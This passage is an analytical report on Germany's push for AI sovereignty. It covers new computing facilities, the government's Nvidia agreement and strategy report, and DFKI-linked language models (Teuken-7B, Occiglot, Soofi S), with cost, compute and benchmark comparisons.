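Krüger warned on 9 November 2025 that Europe had one to one and a half years left, which puts the deadline between November 2026 and May 2027. According to the notice from Saarland University (2025), the United States was far ahead, but Germany could still catch up.

The most substantial facility to open since then is Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich. According to GTAI, Germany's agency for foreign trade and investment, it has about 10,000 Nvidia GPUs, cost around €1 billion and took six months to build. It opened in February 2026, so work must have begun before Krüger spoke. Deutsche Telekom expected it to raise Germany's AI computing power by about 50 per cent. It has more than twice as many GPUs as LEAM would have had, and they are of a much newer type. Telekom and Nvidia built it as a commercial project, which weakens the case that only the state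 would take such a risk. But Telekom has no duty to give researchers cheap computing time, as LEAM would have done.

The gigafactories are much further behind and still out to tender. German bidders have been preparing. In July 2026, Dieter Kranzlmüller of the Leibniz Supercomputing Centre near Munich presented the EU's plans and a proposal called Blue Swan (Kranzlmüller, 2026). Binnig and colleagues wanted everyone to support the research centre in Jülich, which already runs the supercomputer JUPITER, and complained that politicians were treating the choice of site as regional development policy.

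No gigafactory will be running by May 2027. Krüger is unlikely to have expected one, since the plan he had signed six weeks before his television appearance scheduled the first for the end of 2028. He probably meant the time left to make decisions, and there was more activity on those in the autumn of 2026.

On 19 October the economics and research ministries signed a declaration of intent with Nvidia to develop AI models for robots and industrial plants, according to ntv's *Bund kooperiert mit Nvidia bei Entwicklung von KI-Robotik* (2026). EconoTimes' *German Ministries Sign NVIDIA Declaration to Develop Industrial AI Models* (2026) reported that Chancellor Friedrich Merz urged companies to make their data available and that Nvidia announced plans to invest in four German start-ups. The partners want to mobilise at least €100 million. Hintze's *Nvidia-Deal mit Bundesregierung* reported that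 it was still unclear who would get how much, who would own the models and which promises were binding. Of these questions, ownership of the models matters most to someone who wants sovereignty.

Two weeks later, at its digital summit in Berlin, the government presented "KI-Nation Deutschland 2030", a report by a task force from several ministries. According to Hesse's *Deutschland will zur KI-Nation werden* (2026), it contains 18 key measures and measurable targets. Menzel's *Kein Bericht, ein Arbeitsauftrag* (2026) lists among its aims more computing power, capable models and, above all, wider use of AI. The report roughly meets the deadline Krüger and his colleagues had set for a national strategy, but critics doubt that it is one. The Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Mehr Bericht als echte Strategie* (2026) described the ministries as talking to themselves and noted that the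 target year is one year after the current parliament's term ends.

The government is also working within a limited time frame. The agency report *Bundesregierung legt neuen KI-Fahrplan vor* (2026) singled out the next 12 to 18 months, the same span Krüger had named a year earlier. Probably nobody can say when catching up will become impossible, and the figure mainly conveys urgency. If both estimates are right, though, the deadline has moved back by a year and Europe has lost less by waiting than Krüger feared.

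### How large the sums are

Amazon plans to spend about $220 billion on capital projects in 2026, Fortune reported in October. At $1.15 to the euro, that is about €190 billion, or a little over half a billion euros a day. The table compares this with the three projects. Its last column shows how long each would need to train a model the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 (405 billion parameters) on 15 trillion tokens.

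| Project | Cost | GPUs | Time in which Amazon spends as much | Time to train the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAM, as planned in 2023 | €380 million over four years | 4,480 | 17 hours | 2 to 3 years |
| Telekom's Munich centre | About €1 billion | About 10,000 | 2 days | 15 weeks |
| One gigafactory | €3 to 5 billion to build | About 100,000 | 6 to 10 days | 11 days |

This training run takes 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations by the usual rule of thumb. The calculation for Munich and the gigafactory assumes 400 trillion useful operations per GPU per second, with every GPU working on this one model. The calculation for LEAM scales up the partners' estimate for GPT-3, which needed less than a hundredth as much computation.

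LEAM was too small. Training a single model as large as one Meta released in 2024 would have taken most of its four-year life. The Munich facility could do the same job in one season if Telekom turned away all its other customers. That capacity is enough for a serious open model but not for keeping up with frontier developers, who also need compute for experiments, failed runs and serving millions of users.

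The comparison with Amazon is a little unfair, since Amazon also builds warehouses and serves customers worldwide. Europe doesn't need to match Amazon to train one good model. Binnig and colleagues put the cost of training a large foundation model at between €30 million and several hundred million, which a government can afford. Staying at the frontier means paying such sums repeatedly, because each model is soon out of date.

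The estimate for the gigafactory also looks low. Munich cost about €100,000 per GPU, and LEAM's hardware alone would have cost €58,000 per GPU. A gigafactory at €3 to 5 billion works out to only €30,000 to €50,000 per GPU. Bulk discounts will lower the price, but at Munich's rate the gigafactory would cost €10 billion.

### Chips, power and customers

More than two thirds of LEAM's budget was for hardware, and Nvidia would have received most of it. The same is true of Munich and probably of a gigafactory. Binnig and colleagues concede that the chips come mainly from the United States and ask that European semiconductor programmes concentrate on AI hardware. Neither the Nvidia agreement nor a gigafactory full of Nvidia's GPUs builds a European alternative, so Björn Ommer's defence of the agreement as a bridge holds only if someone else is building one.

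Power is expensive in Germany, but it is not the largest cost. If a gigafactory used as much electricity per GPU as LEAM would have at full load, it would draw about 140 megawatts, and every extra ten cents per kilowatt-hour would add about €123 million a year. Writing off an investment of €3 to 5 billion over four years costs €750 million to €1.25 billion a year. A German operator would therefore have a cost disadvantage of perhaps 10 to 16 per cent against a competitor that pays ten cents less. The disadvantage would be larger with newer chips, which draw more power. Binnig and colleagues want to lower the price by law and to put the training centres near power stations that run in all weathers, which in practice means coal, gas or hydropower. Smaller centres could go where wind and solar power are cheap.

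Demand is harder to predict. In the LEAM survey, only 27 per cent of the companies dealing with foundation models were adapting them to their own purposes. The partners expected that share to rise, but they set their price of €2.25 per GPU-hour on the assumption that customers would use every GPU around the clock. At 65 per cent use, the centre would have had to charge about €3.20 to cover its costs, while €2.25 was already in line with the market.

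Binnig and colleagues suggest that the AI agency could act as an anchor customer, guaranteeing a data centre a basic income. This helps the builder but moves the risk of unused machines to the taxpayer. The LEAM partners proposed giving start-ups vouchers for computing time, which would be cheaper. How quickly the start-ups used them would give the government good evidence of whether a larger data centre would find customers, before it spent billions on one.

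## What the model projects with DFKI have produced

DFKI has taken part in three projects to build European language models: OpenGPT-X, Occiglot and Soofi. The largest public grant to any of them is about €20 million, a tiny fraction of what Krüger and his colleagues asked for in 2025. Fraunhofer ran OpenGPT-X and the KI Bundesverband coordinates Soofi, so DFKI led neither of the two bigger projects.

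### OpenGPT-X and Teuken-7B

OpenGPT-X began in January 2022, eleven months before ChatGPT came out. The federal economics ministry paid about €14 million, and two Fraunhofer institutes, IAIS and IIS, led the work. Their partners included DFKI, the research centre in Jülich, TU Dresden, the broadcaster WDR and Aleph Alpha, then Germany's best-known developer of language models. DFKI's language technologists in Berlin, under Georg Rehm, worked mainly on the training text.

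The main result, Teuken-7B, appeared in November 2024. It has seven billion parameters and covers all 24 official languages of the EU. The partners trained it from scratch on about 4 trillion tokens, using JUWELS, a supercomputer in Jülich with Nvidia GPUs. About half of the text was in languages other than English (60 per cent according to the project's own paper), whereas most models of the time were trained largely on English. The partners released one version for research only and another under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use.

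They put a lot of effort into the tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. Developers usually build its vocabulary by merging the letter sequences that occur most often in a sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, "speed limit" might become two tokens and its German equivalent, "Geschwindigkeitsbegrenzung", seven or eight. Each token takes about the same amount of computation, and cloud providers charge by the token, so a German text takes more computation than an English text with the same meaning, and the user pays more for it. A model can also process less German text at once, because the limit is counted in tokens.

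Ali, Fromm and colleagues measured this effect for the project in *Tokenizer Choice for LLM Training* (2024) by training 24 models of 2.6 billion parameters each with different tokenisers. An English-centred tokeniser increased the compute needed to train a multilingual model by up to 68 per cent and made the model perform worse. A tokeniser for five major European languages needed a vocabulary about three times as large as one for English. Teuken-7B has its own tokeniser, with about 250,000 entries.

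The project tested the finished model, Teuken-7B, on four standard benchmarks in 21 European languages. It averaged 54.3 per cent, against 56.3 for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and 52.7 for Mistral 7B. Teuken-7B scored higher than Llama at choosing the sensible ending for a sentence (62.4 to 57.9) but much lower on academic knowledge (42.5 to 57.6). Meta had trained Llama on about 15 trillion tokens, nearly four times as many as Teuken-7B was trained on.

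That was a respectable result for €14 million, but only companies working in one of the smaller EU languages had much reason to switch. Deutsche Telekom later offered Teuken-7B to business customers from its own servers. There is little sign that companies built important products on it.

### Occiglot

Researchers at DFKI and hessian.AI, the AI centre of the state of Hesse, started Occiglot in early 2024, while OpenGPT-X was still running. It was an open research collective without a large grant of its own. Hessian.AI provided time on its supercomputer, which the federal research ministry and the state helped to pay for, and DFKI's OpenGPT-X grant covered some of the data work. DFKI had a much larger role in Occiglot than in the other two projects.

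The collective also saved computation by building on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, instead of starting from random parameters. It continued training the model on 293 billion tokens of English, German, French, Spanish, Italian and program code. It made four bilingual models in the same way, each pairing English with one of the other languages, and released them all in March 2024 under the Apache 2.0 licence. The five-language model took less than a tenth of the computation that Teuken-7B needed.

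Because Occiglot built on Mistral's model, it kept a tokeniser biased towards English. Mistral had not published its training data, so nobody could fully audit what the new models had learned. In the OpenGPT-X tests, Occiglot's five-language model averaged 47.5 per cent, well behind Teuken-7B, but the comparison put Occiglot at a disadvantage because it did not target most of the 21 languages tested.

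Occiglot also published cleaned web text and helped the developer group DiscoResearch adapt Llama 3 to German. Two of that group's founders, Björn Plüster and Jan Philipp Harries, later set up ellamind, one of the companies in Soofi.

### How Soofi S works

Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) returned to training from scratch. The economics ministry provides about €20 million, partly from EU recovery funds. Besides ellamind and DFKI, the partners are Fraunhofer IAIS and IIS, the L3S Research Center in Hanover, TU Darmstadt, the University of Würzburg, the Berlin University of Applied Sciences and the start-up Merantix Momentum.

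DFKI names four of its people as participants: Krüger, Philipp Slusallek, Daniel Porta and Simon Ostermann. Of these, only Ostermann co-wrote the technical report on the first model, *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026). Three of his co-authors also have DFKI affiliations. According to the report, DFKI researchers helped collect data and gave advice, while a team from Fraunhofer IAIS ran the training. DFKI's visible share of the base model is modest, though it may have contributed more to the later chat and reasoning versions.

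The model, Soofi S, is a mixture-of-experts model with 31.6 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3.2 billion for each token. Of its 52 layers, 23 each contain 128 small networks called experts. For each token, a router scores the experts and activates six of them, alongside two that always run. The model can therefore store as much as a 30-billion-parameter network while using roughly as much computation as a 3-billion one.

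Its other unusual feature saves memory on long documents. In a standard language model, every layer stores an entry for each earlier token, so the store keeps growing and slows the model down. Only six layers of Soofi S do this. Another 23 are Mamba layers, which keep a running summary of fixed size. With 32 requests at once, each about 40,000 tokens long, Soofi S produced about 4,800 tokens a second on one GPU. That was nine times as fast as Mistral's Ministral 3 14B and nearly twice as fast as Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, a model of similar design from the Chinese company Alibaba. This speed would help a company that wants to search long technical manuals on its own server.

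### How much computation the training took

The training ran in Telekom's Munich data centre from 24 March to 13 May 2026. It began with 20 trillion tokens of varied text, 7.2 per cent of it German, followed by 6.6 trillion tokens of higher-quality text, 15.3 per cent of it German. A short final stage trained the model to handle documents of up to a million tokens. Good German text is scarce, so the team repeated the best of it several times and added machine translations from English.

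By the usual rule of thumb, counting only the active parameters, the computation was about:

6 × 3.2 × 10⁹ × 26.7 × 10¹² ≈ 5.1 × 10²³ operations

This estimate leaves out experiments and failed runs. It fits the 253,000 GPU-hours that Droste and colleagues report. Together, the two figures would mean that each GPU performed about 560 trillion useful operations per second, a believable rate for Nvidia's B200 chips. At an assumed price of €4 per GPU-hour, the run would have cost about €1 million. Staff, data and trial runs make up most of the cost of a project like this.

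The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The table compares the three projects' training compute with that threshold.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of the AI Act threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teuken-7B | 7 billion | 4 trillion | 1.7 × 10²³ | 1.7% |
| Occiglot, five languages | 7 billion | 0.29 trillion, on top of Mistral's training | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.1% |
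| Soofi S | 3.2 billion | 26.7 trillion | 5.1 × 10²³ | 5% |

Soofi S took three times as much computation as Teuken-7B but a seventieth of what the largest Llama 3 model needed in 2024. Better data and design can make up for some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

### How good Soofi S is

Droste and colleagues compared Soofi S with 15 other open models, all of them base models not yet trained to hold a conversation. The averages below cover many benchmarks in each language, and the last two columns give scores on individual German tests.

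| Model | Developer | German average | English average | Programming | Competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Alibaba, China | 87.6 | 81.3 | 79.0 | 76.5 |
| Soofi S | Soofi, Germany | 85.3 | 77.3 | 84.2 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google, US | 85.1 | 79.0 | 75.6 | 65.6 |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral, France | 84.3 | 77.8 | 72.0 | 55.1 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | Nvidia, US | 80.7 | 76.7 | 79.9 | 58.1 |
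| Apertus 70B | Swiss universities | 79.4 | 71.1 | 50.9 | 29.0 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI, US | 74.7 | 75.8 | 70.8 | 48.5 |

When it announced Soofi S, DFKI said the model led its peer group in German. That is true among fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the parameters. Soofi S also matches or beats Teuken-7B on every German benchmark in the comparison. But Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which has almost the same size and running cost, scores higher on average in both German and English. It is far ahead in German competition mathematics and roughly level with Soofi S in English mathematics. Qwen has since listed a successor in the same size class, Qwen4-35B-A3B.

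The comparison with Nemotron 3 Nano is more relevant to Krüger's case because the two models have the same architecture, so the difference between them comes mainly from the training data. Soofi S, which was trained on more German text, scored 4.6 points higher in German, 15 points higher on a test of German language proficiency, and no lower on average in English. A European team can therefore make an American design clearly better for German users at a cost a ministry can easily afford. This supports Krüger's claim that Europe can build good small models. It does not show that specialisation is enough to beat the best general model of the same size, since Alibaba's model did better without putting German first.

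None of the 15 other models in the table is a frontier model, so the table doesn't show how far Soofi S is behind the strongest American systems. The gap is surely large, given the difference in computation.

The programming scores also need some caution. Soofi S comes first on most of the coding tests but trails on LBPP, which was designed to avoid questions that models might have seen in training. It scores 31.0 there, compared with 38.1 for Nemotron, 32.4 for Qwen and 32.1 for Olmo. The Soofi S team also included paraphrased practice questions from 25 benchmarks in the training data. Other developers do this too, but it can inflate a model's scores.

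For four benchmarks, the team mistakenly used the test questions instead of practice ones. Only one of the four, a test of graduate-level science called GPQA, was part of the evaluation. Shortly after the release, outsiders found reworded GPQA questions in the published data. GPQA's only set of questions is labelled "train", so the team's software had treated them as practice questions. Droste and colleagues removed GPQA from the results, recalculated the averages for every model and changed their procedure. The mistake was embarrassing, but outsiders could find it only because the data was public, and they cannot make the same check on Qwen or Gemma.

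### How much of it is Nvidia's

In DFKI's announcement, Krüger said that Soofi S demonstrates that "Europe holds the keys to the next generation of AI technologies". But much of the technology behind the model came from Nvidia, a US company. The consortium trained the model on up to 512 Nvidia GPUs with Nvidia's training software, and adopted the design of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano unchanged. It also used Nvidia's tokeniser, although OpenGPT-X had built one for European languages.

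Nvidia had also collected, filtered or generated roughly four fifths of the text for the first stage, according to the figures in the technical report. The German part was more European and included web text from the EU-backed HPLT project, openly licensed German documents, and the archives of 916 newspapers and trade publications, which the consortium licensed from the German company Genios.

The consortium borrowed the design because it already worked with the software that companies use to run models, and used Nvidia's training software because its own did not yet support that design. Borrowing the design saved months of work. Nvidia cannot take any of this back, since the consortium has the design, the data and the finished parameters. Anyone can obtain about 99 per cent of the training text, and the report documents the training in enough detail for another team to repeat it.

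The consortium depends on Nvidia for its next model. If Nvidia stopped publishing its designs and datasets, the consortium would have to do much more of the work itself and would still need Nvidia's chips. Soofi S gives its users control over a model they already have, but it is weaker evidence that Europe could keep producing such models alone.

### From 30 billion to 100 billion parameters

L3S Research Center's *SOOFI Launches* described the Soofi consortium's aim as building an open language model with around 100 billion parameters, followed by a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before answering. The model the consortium announced in mid-June 2026 had less than a third as many parameters.

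Since then the consortium has released trial versions rather than bigger models. The Instruct version follows instructions, and two others, named Isar and Rhine, reason step by step. In late July DFKI expected a Soofi chatbot to go online within weeks, according to Deutschlandfunk's *Deutscher KI-Chatbot "Soofi" soll bald an den Start gehen* (2026). In September the consortium was still preparing the general release. Ermisch (2026) reported in *AI made in Germany* that it will develop larger models only if the project continues.

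Computing power need not be the obstacle. A 100-billion-parameter model that also used a tenth of its parameters for each token and learned from the same amount of text would need about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 800,000 GPU-hours at the speed of the first run. The 512 GPUs could finish in a little over two months, for perhaps €3 million. A model of that size that used all its parameters for every token would need ten times as much computation and cross the AI Act's threshold. A government that wants the sparse version can easily afford it, so the delay has more to do with Germany's practice of funding such work one project at a time.

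### Who uses it

The consortium responds to comparisons with ChatGPT or Claude by saying that it is building a base for industry. Jörg Bienert, who heads the KI Bundesverband's Center for Sovereign AI, says companies and public bodies should be able to develop applications using their own data without depending permanently on non-European models. On this view, Soofi S can succeed if it is good enough, cheap to run and open to inspection, even if other models are better.

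Soofi's model was not yet fully open in the summer of 2026. In the model card, the technical description published with the parameters, Soofi called the base model a closed beta for selected partners and "not an open release". The final licence was still to come. Ermisch nevertheless wrote in September that any company could download the model and run it on its own servers, which seems to describe the plan rather than the situation at the time.

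There is little evidence of industrial use. DFKI says that partners are testing Soofi S in real applications, but it doesn't name the partners or give any results. In the summer Soofi was still looking for companies for the next round of trials and asked them to suggest possible uses. On Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, the base model had 609 downloads in a month. The Isar version had about 4,250 soon after the launch, so there was some curiosity. Download counts are a poor measure of demand while access is restricted, and they don't show whether anyone used the model in practice.

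As far as the consortium has disclosed, the training data for Soofi S includes none of the industrial data on which Krüger bases his case, such as machine readings, maintenance records or production plans. Its seven categories are English web pages, academic texts and encyclopaedias, program code, mathematics, reasoning exercises, sample instructions and answers, and German text. None of the published benchmarks tests a factory task. Companies would have to add industrial data themselves, and they could add it to Qwen or Ministral instead.

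The approach may still be right. In their October statements on the Nvidia agreement, Glauner and colleagues said Europe's best chance of catching up was in specific AI applications. A useful test would be to train Soofi S and Qwen3.5 further on the same company documents and compare them on a real job, such as finding the cause of a fault from years of repair reports. If Soofi S came close, many manufacturers would probably accept a slightly weaker model in return for knowing what went into it.

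It will have domestic competition for those customers. In October Aleph Alpha, the former OpenGPT-X partner, presented Kolibri, a specialised language model for public administration and industry, according to Pforzheimer-Zeitung's *Aleph Alpha* (2026). The company has also agreed to build a transatlantic sovereign AI business with Cohere, a Canadian developer. A manufacturer that wants a German model with supplier support may prefer Kolibri to a free model from a research consortium whose funding could run out.
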